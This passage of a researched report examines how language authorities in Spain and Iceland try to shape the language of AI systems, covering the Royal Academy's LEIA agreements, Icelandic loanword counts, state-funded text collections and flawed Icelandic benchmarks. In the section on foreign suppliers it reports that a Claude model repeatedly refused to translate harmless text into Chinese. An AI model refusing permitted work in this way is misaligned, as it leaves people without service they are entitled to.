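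Norway's state language council, Språkrådet, reported in 2025 that Norwegian was under growing pressure from English in universities and in widely used digital tools. Fewer than one in ten doctoral dissertations in Norway are written in Norwegian, according to Norwegian SciTech News. Chatbots can hardly have caused most of this, since academics had strong reasons to publish in English long before chatbots appeared.

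Translation could also work in the other direction, because a researcher who can have a model translate a paper well has less reason to write it in English. In data up to 2024, Koo, Kim and Kim found that chatbot words were much more common in the English abstracts of Korean articles than in the Korean ones. According to Lee, one of their explanations is that authors wrote the Korean abstract themselves and used a model to produce the English version. By 2026, Korean articles still had Korean abstracts, though chatbot words had become common in those too.

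Immigrants may benefit in a similar way. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 60.7 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations were in English, and the rest were in languages such as Persian, Chinese and Yoruba. A Persian speaker can explain a complaint in Persian and get a letter in English to send to the council. But someone who needs this help may not be able to check whether the letter is accurate.

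In *Language Policy and Planning in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a call for papers from a language-planning journal, Liddicoat (2026) writes that AI may give people access to information across languages, or it may deepen the advantage of languages that already have the most text. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, and record the language of both their prompts and what they publish or send.

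## Spain: the Royal Academy's rulings and its work with technology companies

The Royal Spanish Academy (Real Academia Española), founded in 1713, publishes a dictionary, a grammar and spelling rules that schools and publishers treat as standard Spanish. It cannot force anyone to follow them, but the spelling reforms that researchers have measured became dominant in print within about ten years. There is no comparable evidence that the Academy influences which words people choose. In 2019 it began asking technology companies to build its standard into their products. Several companies now use its dictionary, but nobody seems to have measured whether their language models write differently as a result.

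### Spelling reforms in two centuries of books

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) tracked 2,541 changes in Spanish and English through Google's collection of digitized books from 1800 to 2008 in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*. For each year, they calculated the new form's share of all uses of the old and new forms, which they called the implantation coefficient. They then used the speed of each change to estimate γ (gamma), the strength of any authority behind it.

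| Who promoted the new form | Cases | Example | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Academy | 23 Spanish spellings | *quando* → *cuando* ("when") | 0.2 |
| Dictionaries and reformers | 900 American spellings | *centre* → *center* | 0.02 |
| No authority | The accent in one Spanish adverb | *solo* → *sólo* ("only") | 0.003 |
| No authority | Past subjunctive of 1,571 Spanish verbs | *colgase* → *colgara* ("hung") | almost 0 |
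| No authority | 46 American words and expressions | *rubbish* → *garbage* | almost 0 |

The new spelling took over abruptly after an Academy ruling. When the researchers lined up the words by the year of the ruling, the curves for reforms as far apart as 1815 and 1954 looked much the same, although the 1815 data come from only 59 books and the 1954 data from 2,774.

American spellings spread more smoothly, and at very different times. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". That gap would be odd if dictionaries had caused the change, since a dictionary that recommends "behavior" also implies "behaviors". The Spanish subjunctive changed more slowly still. Writers chose the *-se* ending about 80 per cent of the time in the early nineteenth century and about 20 per cent two centuries later.

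The model behind these estimates makes simple assumptions about writers. A fraction *c* of them always use the same form. Of the rest, a fraction γ follow the authority, and the others copy what they read, choosing each form as often as it currently appears. If the committed writers prefer the old form, the new form's share changes like this:

share next year = (1 − c)(1 − γ) × share this year + (1 − c)γ

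The best fit for the Academy's rulings was γ = 0.2 and c = 0.006, with a share of 42 per cent in the year of the ruling. The formula then gives a share of about 80 per cent after five years and 92 per cent after ten. An American spelling that had just become as common as its British equivalent would need about fifty years to reach 75 per cent.

A good fit does not prove that writers behave this way, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves that rise and level off. The timing is better evidence. Sudden changes followed rulings on four dates spread over 140 years, which is hard to explain unless the rulings caused much of the change. Berthele looked for a similar break after French terms became official and found none. The starting share of 42 per cent does suggest that some printers had already switched, though it may include books published later in the year of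 the ruling.

Amato and colleagues studied only changes that happened, so their results cannot show how often the Academy's rulings fail. The 23 words also represent far fewer than 23 decisions, because 13 of them come from the 1815 reform, which replaced *q* with *c* in words such as *quando* and *quatro* ("four").

There is little reason to expect a new word recommended by an academy to spread as fast as a new spelling. *Quando* and *cuando* sound the same and mean the same, so a writer loses nothing by switching, and a proofreader can correct a whole book without consulting the author. Replacing "streaming" with a Spanish word may change the tone of a sentence, and the new word has to compete with the one people use in speech. The study did not test this, because no language authority had recommended any of the competing words it used as examples, such as "garbage" and "rubbish".

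### The accent in *sólo*

The accent in *sólo* is a harder case than the old reforms, because the Academy asked writers to give up something they found useful. *Solo* can mean "alone" or "only", so *trabaja solo los domingos* may mean that someone works alone on Sundays or only on Sundays. Writers had long used an accent to mark the second meaning, and the Academy added *sólo* to its dictionary in 1956. The accented form spread until it became the more common form in books. In 2010 the Academy withdrew its support for the accent.

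Many writers objected. In 2014 an article in the newspaper *ABC*, cited by Amato and colleagues, still called it the accent that set the Academy against writers. The digitized books in the study stop in 2008, so they cannot show which side prevailed.

Its model suggests why such resistance could matter. In the old reforms c was only 0.006, mostly because reprints and historical works kept the old spelling. With so few holdouts, the new spelling could reach 97 per cent. If 10 per cent of writers had refused to switch, it would have stalled at about 64 per cent, because people who copy what they read would have kept picking up the old form. A count of books published since 2010 would show whether *sólo* is disappearing as fast as *quando* did, but it would have to separate the two meanings of *solo*, which can't be done from the yearly totals.

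### English words in the Spanish press

The best recent figures on vocabulary come from an automatic monitor of anglicisms in newspapers and magazines from Spain. The monitor has collected articles every day since April 2020, at first from 8 sources and now from 26 (Álvarez-Mellado 2026, *Observatorio Lázaro*).

The monitor finds anglicisms with a neural network that she trained on newspaper text with the borrowings marked by hand. The network classifies words by their context, because a list of English words would not be enough. *Pie* is Spanish for "foot" but an anglicism in *pie de limón* ("lemon pie"), and "Cash" may be a singer's surname. The monitor covers only words that Spanish has not absorbed, which excludes *bar* and *fútbol*.

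By July 2026 it had found about two million borrowings in 993 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), or roughly one in every 500. Álvarez-Mellado checked 1,000 detections by hand and estimates that 87 per cent of all detections are correct. In an earlier test, the software missed about 18 per cent of anglicisms. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the rate only from 2.02 to 2.14 per 1,000 tokens.

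The rate varies widely by subject, from 592 anglicisms per million tokens in national news to 5,041 on technology pages and 10,471 on fashion pages. A hundred words, led by "look", "online" and "influencer", make up 51 per cent of all uses, while more than half of the recorded words occur only once. A language office that wanted to reduce English in the press would therefore do better to concentrate on a few dozen common words than to coin an equivalent for every new one, since most new words disappear on their own.

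Álvarez-Mellado describes the rate as stable from 2023 to 2025. Her yearly figures for all sources combined decline slightly, from 2,065 per million tokens in 2023 to 1,904 in 2025 and 1,733 in the first seven months of 2026. But the software has not changed since August 2022, so it may be missing words that entered Spanish later. She warns that the figures may overstate any fall and understate any rise.

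So far there is no sign that chatbots have filled Spanish newspapers with English words. But the figures cannot rule out an effect, because the software and the list of sources both changed in 2022, and comparable data begin only around the time of ChatGPT's release.

The monitor also cannot show whether journalists follow the Academy. It stores only sentences in which it detected a borrowing, so it doesn't record how often journalists chose a Spanish word instead. The Academy also accepts some of these borrowings. "Influencer", the third most frequent anglicism in the database, entered the Academy's dictionary in October 2026, according to Europa Press' *'IA', 'trans', 'AOVE', 'influencer', 'gordofobia', 'burrata', 'edadista' y 'QR'* (2026). Álvarez-Mellado treats a word as absorbed once reference dictionaries print it without italics or quotation marks. Under that definition, the Academy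 could reduce the number of anglicisms by accepting them, even if nobody changed how they write.

### What the technology companies agreed to

In November 2019 the Academy presented Lengua Española e Inteligencia Artificial ("Spanish Language and Artificial Intelligence"), or LEIA, a programme it had started with the telecommunications company Telefónica. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Twitter signed a declaration of intent to use the Academy's materials in their word processors, search engines, messaging systems, social networks and voice assistants, and to follow its criteria for good Spanish (esmartcity.es, 2019). The Academy said it would develop a certificate of good usage for companies in the programme.

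A declaration of intent is a weak commitment, and published accounts mention no deadline or penalty. OpenAI did not sign the declaration, though Iceland later worked with the company directly.

The early work concerned spelling checkers more than AI-generated text. Telefónica tested Microsoft Word and Google Docs in 2019 and found that about 10 per cent of the words they failed to recognise were in the Academy's dictionary, according to Telos. A better word list could fix that problem, and the agreements that followed mostly supplied one:

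- Google added the dictionary's definitions to its search engine and the Academy's word list to Gboard, its keyboard, so that corrections follow the Academy (Diario de Los Andes). The two organisations presented the results in December 2023, in RAE's *La Real Academia Española y Google presentan los resultados de su colaboración* (2023).
- Microsoft gained access to about 375,000 sets of dictionary data, with annual updates, for its Office programs, the Bing search engine and other services, according to Yates-Roberts, in *Microsoft partners with Royal Spanish Academy for language resources*. Mercado Negro reported that the agreement also extended to the training of AI models.
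- Amazon worked with the Academy on a tool for studying how people use Spanish online, according to INAP (2023), a summary from Spain's public administration institute.

The Gboard change probably matters most for everyday writing, since it affects the suggestions people see as they type. Giving a language model a dictionary is likely to have a much smaller effect. Even if each of Microsoft's 375,000 sets of data contained 100 tokens, together they would make up less than one part in 20,000 of a trillion-token training text. Learning a word's definition also doesn't make a model more likely to use that word instead of a rival, and a dictionary doesn't address English interference in sentence structure.

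The certificate has made little visible progress. In March 2022 the government and the Academy signed an agreement on LEIA, published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, as *Resolución de 11 de marzo de 2022, de la Secretaría de Estado* (2022). Its list of activities included a "digital seal" for AI tools that use Spanish appropriately. But the annex listing products and deadlines had no entry for the seal, and the agreement excluded technology companies from carrying out the work. A revised annex in the BOE's *Resolución de 12 de abril de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025) also omitted the seal and included no test of the companies' models.

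The Academy's director, Santiago Muñoz Machado, told portalpolitico.tv that the Academy hoped to issue certificates once it was sure that machines used Spanish as competently as a person. The Academy does not appear to have issued any. To certify a model, it would need a set of prompts, a list of acceptable answers and a pass mark, and it would have to repeat the test whenever a company replaced the model.

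The public money went mainly to the Academy's own tools. A €5 million grant awarded in December 2022 paid for them, and the deadline was moved to June 2025. In a press release, RAE (2024) promised free and open access to the tools through its website. Lorenci (2025) reports in *The RAE Advances on the Shoulders of the Giant of Artificial Intelligence* that the Academy presented five tools in November 2025. Its staff were already using them, but the public would get access only "soon", with no date given.

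One of the tools searches a million words and expressions a day for items missing from the dictionary, such as *juernes* (a blend of the words for "Thursday" and "Friday") and "podcast". Another checks a user's text and explains its suggestions with links to the Academy's rules. It never corrects anything automatically, so a writer who prefers *sólo* can keep the accent.

These tools may help the Academy notice new words earlier, which matters because late replacements often fail, but they do not change what a company's chatbot writes. To measure whether the Academy's materials do, a company could train or instruct the same model with and without them, give both versions the same requests, and compare how often each used the recommended forms. Comparing Microsoft's models with those of a company outside the programme would be much less informative because the models differ in many other ways.

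### Who decides what correct Spanish is

In a speech in May 2023, Muñoz Machado, a legal scholar, said that the Academy has never been able to punish anyone, but its prestige makes its rules a kind of "soft law" that educated people follow. Technology companies can now spread usages that differ from those of ordinary speakers. He warned that AI systems might overrepresent the Spanish of certain regions or of programmers, creating "digital dialects" that would strain the unity of a language with almost 600 million speakers. He also argued that people with few digital skills need clear language to exercise their rights. The Academy has to persuade the companies that build these systems to follow its rules, because its prestige has no effect on the systems themselves.

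The last point is persuasive, but the fear of fragmentation is harder to assess. Most of the evidence on AI-generated text suggests convergence, but models differ in the words they use most, so digital dialects are possible. Researchers could look for them by giving several systems the same Spanish prompts and checking which country's vocabulary each one uses.

In *Language in the age of AI technology*, Erdocia, Schneider and Migge (2025) read the speech, along with other material from the Academy and the press, as part of a struggle for power. They argue that the Academy presents machine language as inauthentic and destructive while its authority is passing to private companies. Those companies choose the training text and keep it from public inspection, and the text their systems produce influences what people regard as correct. The Academy once treated its authority as self-evident but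 now has to justify it, and does so by presenting itself as a defender of speakers' rights against foreign companies.

Erdocia and colleagues also note that the Academy itself promotes a neutral Spanish that belongs to no particular country, similar to the placeless language it criticises in machines.

Their evidence consists of statements by the Academy and its director, so it cannot show how much influence has moved to the companies. Through Gboard, the Academy's word list now reaches people who have never opened its dictionary, but this new kind of reach depends on Google, which designs the keyboard and decides how strongly to push a correction. The old spelling reforms probably depended on publishers in much the same way, but there were many publishers, and most of them worked in Spanish-speaking countries.

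The Academy also depends on the technology it warns about. In November 2025 Muñoz Machado called AI an indispensable ally in the Academy's work. A year later, according to El Espectador's *La RAE presenta una nueva edición del diccionario* (2026), the Academy presented its new dictionary as made without AI. The two statements are compatible if software finds possible new words and people write the entries, but they show that the Academy is careful to separate its own Spanish from that of machines.

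### Objections to a standard centred on Spain

Fewer than one in ten Spanish speakers live in Spain. Since the 1990s the Royal Academy has officially recognised several standards of Spanish as equal, under the slogan "unity in diversity". It works with the academies of other countries through an association of 23 members. Critics such as the linguist José del Valle say that Madrid still dominates the association and that the relationship preserves a colonial hierarchy.

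Erdocia and colleagues think LEIA makes this worse, because the Academy in Madrid manages the European money and negotiates with the technology companies. They also object to Muñoz Machado's phrase "the orderly expansion of Spanish" because it leaves out Spain's colonial history. Another objection, from Latin American scholarship, is that LEIA abandons the idea that diversity is a source of wealth and promotes a simplified, global Spanish in partnership with multinational companies.

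The Academy can answer some of this. All 23 academies worked on the October 2026 dictionary, which has about 5,000 additions and changes and covers American Spanish more widely, according to El Nuevo Día's *El nuevo diccionario de la RAE incorpora cerca de 5,000 novedades* (2026). One LEIA tool collects regional usage by asking speakers questions in games. But adding Mexican or Argentine words to a dictionary does not give those countries' academies more say in the Academy's agreements with Google.

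The agreements could also affect how much regional variety survives in writing. If a keyboard treats every word outside the dictionary as a mistake, a Peruvian may replace a local word with one that people use everywhere. But if the Academy's list contains local words that the previous list lacked, writers may keep more of them. Google could check by comparing how often Gboard replaced regional words in each country before and after it adopted the Academy's list.

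## Iceland: few loanwords and a state programme for language technology

Icelandic newspapers use far fewer modern loanwords than newspapers elsewhere in the Nordic countries. Iceland's language planners usually name new things with words built from native material. A computer, for example, is a *tölva*, from the words for "number" and "prophetess". The country has only about 400,000 inhabitants, so software companies have little commercial reason to support its language. The state therefore pays for text collections and tools that any company may use for free. OpenAI has used some of this text to train its GPT models since 2023, and their Icelandic has improved. Nobody seems to have checked whether the models use as few loanwords as Icelandic journalists do.

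### Loanwords in Nordic newspapers

Researchers in a Nordic project counted loanwords in newspapers from 1975 and 2000 in seven language communities, with separate samples for Swedish in Sweden and in Finland. They counted only words that had entered each language after 1945. *Islandsk* (Selback 2007) found 507 such loanwords among the 297,847 words in eight issues of Icelandic newspapers, or 17 per 10,000. *Avisspråket i Norden* (Sandøy 2007) compared the seven communities and separated advertisements from editorial text, meaning everything else in the newspaper. The table gives post-1945 loanwords per 10,000 words.

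| Language | All text | Advertisements | Editorial text | Editorial, 1975 | Editorial, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 17 | 56 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Finnish | 27 | 66 | 22 | 6 | 35 |
| Faroese | 45 | 102 | 20 | 11 | 27 |
| Swedish (Finland) | 64 | 140 | 53 | 32 | 68 |
| Danish | 84 | 159 | 62 | 31 | 82 |
| Swedish (Sweden) | 109 | 169 | 59 | 33 | 70 |
| Norwegian | 111 | 171 | 67 | 21 | 88 |

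The figures for all text exaggerate Iceland's lead. Advertisements contain more loanwords in every language, and they made up only 15 per cent of the Icelandic sample, compared with 42 per cent of the Norwegian and 45 per cent of the Swedish one. If the Norwegian sample had also been 15 per cent advertisements, its rate would have been about 83 instead of 111 (0.15 × 171 + 0.85 × 67), still almost five times the Icelandic rate. The advertisements also explain why Swedish seems to have many more loanwords than Danish, even though the Danish papers used slightly more in editorial text.

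Selback (2007), in *Norsk*, points out another reason the Norwegian total is too high. Three quarters of the Norwegian text came from 2000, when loanwords were more common, compared with about two thirds of the Icelandic text. But the Norwegian rate for 2000 alone was the highest of the seven, which surprised the researchers because Nordic people generally think of Norwegian as fairly resistant to foreign words.

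In Iceland the rate for all text rose from 10 in 1975 to 21 in 2000. Much of this rise comes from how the researchers defined a modern loanword. The 1975 papers could contain only 30 years' worth of new loanwords, while the 2000 papers could contain 55. If borrowing had continued at a steady pace and no loanword had dropped out of use, the rate would still have risen about 1.8 times. Sandøy concludes that borrowing sped up a great deal in Norwegian and Finnish but not substantially in Icelandic.

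The exact figures are uncertain because the samples are small. Only three Icelandic issues came from 2000, and the rate in a single newspaper can vary a lot from day to day. For example, two issues of the Norwegian daily *Aftenposten* from that year had rates of about 120 and 170. But the difference between Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages is too large to be due to chance.

Icelandic papers also probably did not write less about modern things. Sandøy lists native words that had become well established in Icelandic, including *farsími* ("mobile phone"), *hönnun* ("design") and *loftpúði* ("airbag"), where several of the other languages had borrowed the English word. Planners did not always succeed in replacing English loanwords. "Fax", which had no established Icelandic replacement, was the most frequent loanword in the Icelandic sample, and "CD" was common even though *geisladiskur*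 was available.

### Older borrowings and informal writing

Icelandic has also lost many older loanwords. From the fifteenth century on, it borrowed words with the German prefix *be-*, mostly through Danish, which still has *betale* ("pay") and *behov* ("need"). A historical dictionary lists almost 300 of them. *Loanwords with the prefix be- in Modern Icelandic* (Óskarsson, 2015) reports that hardly any are usable in Icelandic today, although such words are an important part of Danish, Swedish and Norwegian.

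The disappearance of the *be-* words, which purists attacked, may be a smaller success for language planning than it appears, because Óskarsson doubts that ordinary people ever used them much. He searched 1,640 private letters from the nineteenth century and found no sign that the words had been common, and a brief comparison with a large collection of periodicals suggested the same. The number of new *be-* words also fell sharply during that century. In *The Icelandic Language at the Time of the Reformation*, he adds that many loanwords of the sixteenth century never spread beyond religious and official texts. The purists may therefore have removed these words mainly from writing, as the Turkish reformers did with many Arabic ones.

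Informal Icelandic contains more loanwords than newspaper Icelandic. For his doctoral thesis, Håkan Jansson searched newspapers, blogs and online chats, and compared radio language from 1990, 2000 and 2010. He found words such as *kúl* ("cool"), *plís* ("please") and *beibí* ("baby"), mostly in spontaneous writing online but also in live broadcasts, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Kúl, Beibí and Plís New Words in Informal Icelandic*. Jansson's explanation is that no one proofreads a chat message before it is sent.

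His findings do not show how often Icelanders use such words in conversation, or how much of the increase is new. People may have said *plís* for decades before they began writing it online. But the contrast with edited text is the same as in Quebec, where company websites mostly used official terms and people describing pictures mostly did not.

### Why Icelandic has so few loanwords

One common explanation is grammar. An Icelandic noun changes its form for four cases and two numbers, and a foreign word may not fit any of the patterns. Jansson worries that new loanwords will leave people unsure how to inflect them. This could make a writer hesitate, but three facts suggest that grammar is not the main cause:

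- Finnish also has complex grammar, and in 1975 its newspapers had almost as few loanwords as Icelandic ones. By 2000 they had nearly three times as many, although Finnish grammar had hardly changed.
- In 2000, Icelandic advertisements contained about seven times as many loanwords as the editorial text printed beside them. Advertisers and journalists use the same grammar.
- Icelandic newspapers avoided English words in particular. Sandøy's figures imply that English loanwords were about an eighth as common in Icelandic editorial text as in that of Sweden, while loanwords from other languages were more than half as common. Grammar should have been just as much of an obstacle to Italian or Japanese words, though the Icelandic sample contained only about 70 loanwords from languages other than English.

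The independence movement is a more plausible cause. The University of Gothenburg's account links Icelandic purism to the long separation from Denmark, from the second half of the nineteenth century until some decades after full independence in 1944. Icelanders avoided Danish words to show that they were a separate nation. Sandøy finds that this explanation does not work for the Nordic countries in general, mainly because Norway also had a national movement with a strong interest in language, yet its newspapers used the most loanwords in 2000. An independence movement may start a purist tradition, but evidently something else has to sustain it.

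Public attitudes could do that, although people's stated opinions are not a reliable guide. In an opinion poll from the same Nordic project, Norwegians seemed fairly purist. But in a test designed to reveal unconscious attitudes, they were very favourable to English, which matches their newspapers better.

None of the studies isolates the effect of schooling. Jansson found that the increase in loanwords coincided with more travel abroad and a sharp rise in the number of university students in the 1990s, so more education does not necessarily mean fewer loanwords. Readers' letters in the Icelandic papers had 21 loanwords per 10,000 words, about twice the rate in news articles. The letter writers had also been to Icelandic schools, which suggests that the journalists' professional training and the papers' editing made a difference, though the sample of letters was less than 10,000 words.

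Leading articles and commentary had the lowest rate, 3 per 10,000. Experts often write these, and in several of the other languages they use specialist loanwords. Selback attributes the Icelandic result to the writers' strong wish to avoid such words and to a long tradition of creating Icelandic specialist terms. She thinks the purist policy has succeeded far better with journalists than with advertisers.

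Planning probably explains a good deal of the low rate in edited text, but only because editors and writers want to follow it. Planners supply a word like *hönnun*, which a journalist who dislikes "design" can use instead. The newspaper counts cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of this willingness, because Iceland has had both for as long as anyone has counted. A study of individual terms before and after their approval would help. Sandøy finds the usual explanations unconvincing and concludes that changing vocabulary takes an unusually active and focused effort.

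### Free text for any company that wants it

Icelanders increasingly encounter English in games, videos and software that Icelandic editors don't control. In 2014 the parliament unanimously passed a resolution on Icelandic in the digital world, and the government later funded a national language technology programme. By the time it ended in 2023, the programme had produced large collections of Icelandic text, speech recordings, a spelling and grammar checker, and speech and translation software. Members of the public donated thousands of hours of voice recordings, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs.

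Iceland's second programme, the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), proposes spending at least 285 million krónur a year (about $2 million) on new development, maintenance, management and grants to organisations that put the tools to use. This is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading language model, so the plan depends on foreign companies to train the models.

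For this reason, the most important decision was probably to release the results under licences that permit commercial use. The Spanish Academy negotiated with technology companies one by one, whereas any company can download the Icelandic material without asking. But this gives Iceland no bargaining power, because a company that already has the text does not have to promise to produce good Icelandic, let alone use the official terms.

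Literary text was harder to obtain because authors feared piracy and imitation. Under a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland, the programme cuts donated book manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them, and by default omits the authors' names. A model can still learn vocabulary and sentence structure from these fragments, but it cannot reproduce a whole novel or write in the style of a named author. It also cannot learn from them how a long Icelandic story is structured.

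### What human feedback did for GPT-4

In May 2022 Iceland's president and its culture minister led a delegation to technology companies in the United States. Its most successful meeting was with OpenAI. In March 2023 the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind announced that it was working with OpenAI on GPT-4, according to the news list in Miðeind's *Fréttir og greinar*.

OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the first stage, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning. Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers to give GPT-4 requests. The model wrote four answers to each request, and the volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI then trained the model further on these choices and corrections, making answers like the preferred ones more likely.

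OpenAI reports that the method can produce results with only 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, and the model still could not write grammatical Icelandic. The difference probably has more to do with the models than with the training method. GPT-4 already wrote much better Icelandic than its predecessors, so the volunteers only had to refine an ability that GPT-3 largely lacked.

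Many mistakes remained after one round of feedback. In an answer OpenAI published about Icelandic babies napping outdoors, adjectives had the wrong gender and one word was misspelt. Even the corrected version contains the phrase *nægur klætt*, which OpenAI translates as "enough dressed".

Such feedback is also a slow way to teach a model vocabulary. A volunteer who chooses among four answers can reward an Icelandic term only if the model has produced it. Otherwise the volunteer must type it in, and a few hundred edited answers can cover only a tiny part of a language's specialist vocabulary. Names are a similar problem. GPT-4 correctly gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name, *Andrés Önd*, which GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT model had got wrong. It most likely learned the name from its training text.

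The second stage was therefore more promising for vocabulary. By September 2024 Iceland had made over 4 billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, which used such text in GPT-4 Turbo and later models. In November 2023 Miðeind announced that GPT-4 had become much better at Icelandic. Miðeind also found in experiments that the models handled rare letters badly and split Icelandic words into too many tokens, which makes a model slower and more expensive to use. OpenAI adopted a larger, more multilingual set of tokens for GPT-4o.

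The culture ministry reports that Miðeind's tests confirmed a gradual improvement in Icelandic with each update of the GPT models. It is hard to say how much of this Iceland caused, because the models were improving in most languages at the same time. As with the Spanish Academy's materials, finding out would require comparing the same model with and without the Icelandic text.

Icelandic representatives also made their case to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which have been less willing to help. By March 2024 some products supported Icelandic well, while others left it out. The University of Iceland and Miðeind also joined a European Union project to build a large model for the Germanic languages. Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026) reports that a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI in October 2026,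 some of them about language technology, data and copyright. All Things Nordic's *Icelandic Language Day 2026* (2026) reports that the operating systems of everyday devices were still a problem for Icelandic in November 2026.

### Tests of a model's Icelandic

Iceland can judge these efforts only if it can measure how good a model's Icelandic is. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to every model. Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson built one at the Árni Magnússon Institute, the state's research institute for Icelandic. *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first linguistic benchmark for Icelandic that native speakers made by hand. The leading models of the time still had room for improvement on it.

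Most benchmarks cost less to make because developers use software to translate English tests into Icelandic, often without any Icelander reading the result. In its 2024 advice for other small languages, the culture ministry included machine translation as one way to create benchmarks but warned that people might have to correct the translations.

Two years later, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined 12 benchmarks for Icelandic. Three of them read random samples and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and obviously poor machine translation. The tests that people had written, translated or checked were generally much better:

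- HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense, had no valid item in a sample of 250, and almost all the items were severely flawed.
- MMLU, a machine-translated set of exam questions, had less than 10 per cent valid items, though the sample contained only 28.
- ARC-Challenge, a set of American school science questions, exists in two machine translations. In the one used by EuroEval, a European ranking of language models, 20 per cent of the items were valid and 37 per cent severely flawed. In Miðeind's version the figures were 55 and 7 per cent.
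- WinoGrande, which people translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

Some of the mistakes are absurd. Miðeind's translation of ARC-Challenge gave most people Icelandic names, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his method of treating milk. One question in the EuroEval version consists of the word *gös* ("gases") repeated 399 times. In Belebele, a reading test, the country Turkey became *kalkúnn*, the bird. The test's creators had said they used no machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect the Icelandic translators did.

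The three readers often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They also disagreed a good deal on some tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. On HellaSwag they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, so their disagreement is no reason to trust the test.

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly. Suppose that 37 per cent of the questions are so garbled that every model has to guess among four answers. A model that gets 90 per cent of the sound questions right would score about 66 per cent overall, and one that gets 80 per cent right would score about 60. The better model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to six, and a smaller lead is easier to mistake for chance. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not test whether the flaws had changed any rankings. They are more worried that developers will use such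 benchmarks to improve their models, and that the models will then learn to do well on Icelandic that Icelanders would not write.

Even if these tests were flawless, they would not answer a language planner's main question, which is whether models use official Icelandic terms when they write. Most of the tests ask a model to choose an answer or judge a sentence, so a model could get a perfect score and still write "CD" instead of *geisladiskur*. Apart from a test with terms from European Economic Area law, there seems to be little work on this question. Researchers could ask several models for Icelandic news articles, count the modern loanwords per 10,000 words and compare the results with the newspaper counts. Ideally, they would also collect a new sample from human journalists, since the last one is from 2000.

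### Relying on a foreign supplier

A new model can be worse at Icelandic than the one it replaces. In 2025 Miðeind found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in 2024, was better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* that they therefore chose the older model for their translation system, Erlendur. In an international contest that year, Erlendur came third in translation from English into Icelandic, behind a human translator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 ranked between eighth and tenth.

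The contest does not prove that Claude 3.5 was the better translator, because Erlendur also looks words up in a dictionary and corrects the grammar of the finished text, and nobody entered Claude 3.5 without these additions. Miðeind's other evidence is its own public ranking, where Claude 3.5 was the best of the Claude models. But one of the six tests in that ranking is a version of ARC-Challenge that Claude 3.5 itself translated, and it may do better on questions in its own wording. Miðeind's experience with the models supports the ranking, but a blind comparison by Icelandic readers would be more convincing.

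If the observation is right, it shows how little control speakers of a small language have over a commercial model. Developers presumably judge a new version mainly by its performance in the languages and tasks that most of their customers use, so it can improve on those and get worse at Icelandic without the developer noticing. Customers can keep using the old version only as long as the supplier offers it, and Claude 3.5 was already close to withdrawal when Miðeind entered the contest.

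Miðeind also had unexpected trouble in the same contest when it used Claude 3.5 to translate harmless text into Chinese. The service kept refusing, with a message that it had blocked the content. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, so Miðeind switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for that task. It has since moved Erlendur to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Miðeind could make these changes easily because it had designed Erlendur so that the underlying model could be replaced, and it used its tests to choose the replacement. Being able to switch models protects Miðeind against a bad decision by one company, but not against several companies neglecting Icelandic at once. It also helps only those who test each new version. Most people who write with a chatbot use whatever model the company supplies, and would not know if its Icelandic had changed.

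All the models in Miðeind's comparison are now old, and no Icelandic ranking of the models current in late 2026 seems to be available. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions, but solving a problem in Icelandic is different from writing the language well. Newer models have probably improved at Icelandic, as at most things, but the strongest model overall may not be the best in a small language. In June 2026 a smaller Gemini model was still beating larger ones at Irish, according to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

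Icelanders disagree about how independent their country needs to be in AI. In March 2026 the culture minister defined AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence the technology. Arnþórsson (2026) argues in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* that the state must build its own language model. Einarsson (2026) thinks, in *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan*, that Iceland does not need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad.

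In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026), of the University of Iceland, trained a series of models on 9 billion tokens of open Icelandic text. They are encoders, which analyse text for tasks such as search and classification but do not write it, so they cannot replace a chatbot. The largest did better than IceBERT, the standard Icelandic encoder, on all eleven tasks he tried.

He made his best model, however, by taking an encoder that other researchers had trained on English and continuing its training in Icelandic. Among the larger models he tested, this method was not significantly worse on four of the tasks than training a new model on four times as much Icelandic text. Even a model made in Iceland may therefore get much of its ability from training on English. But the university has the English encoder as a file on its own computers, so no supplier can withdraw it or change how it works.

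## Official term lists inside translation and writing systems

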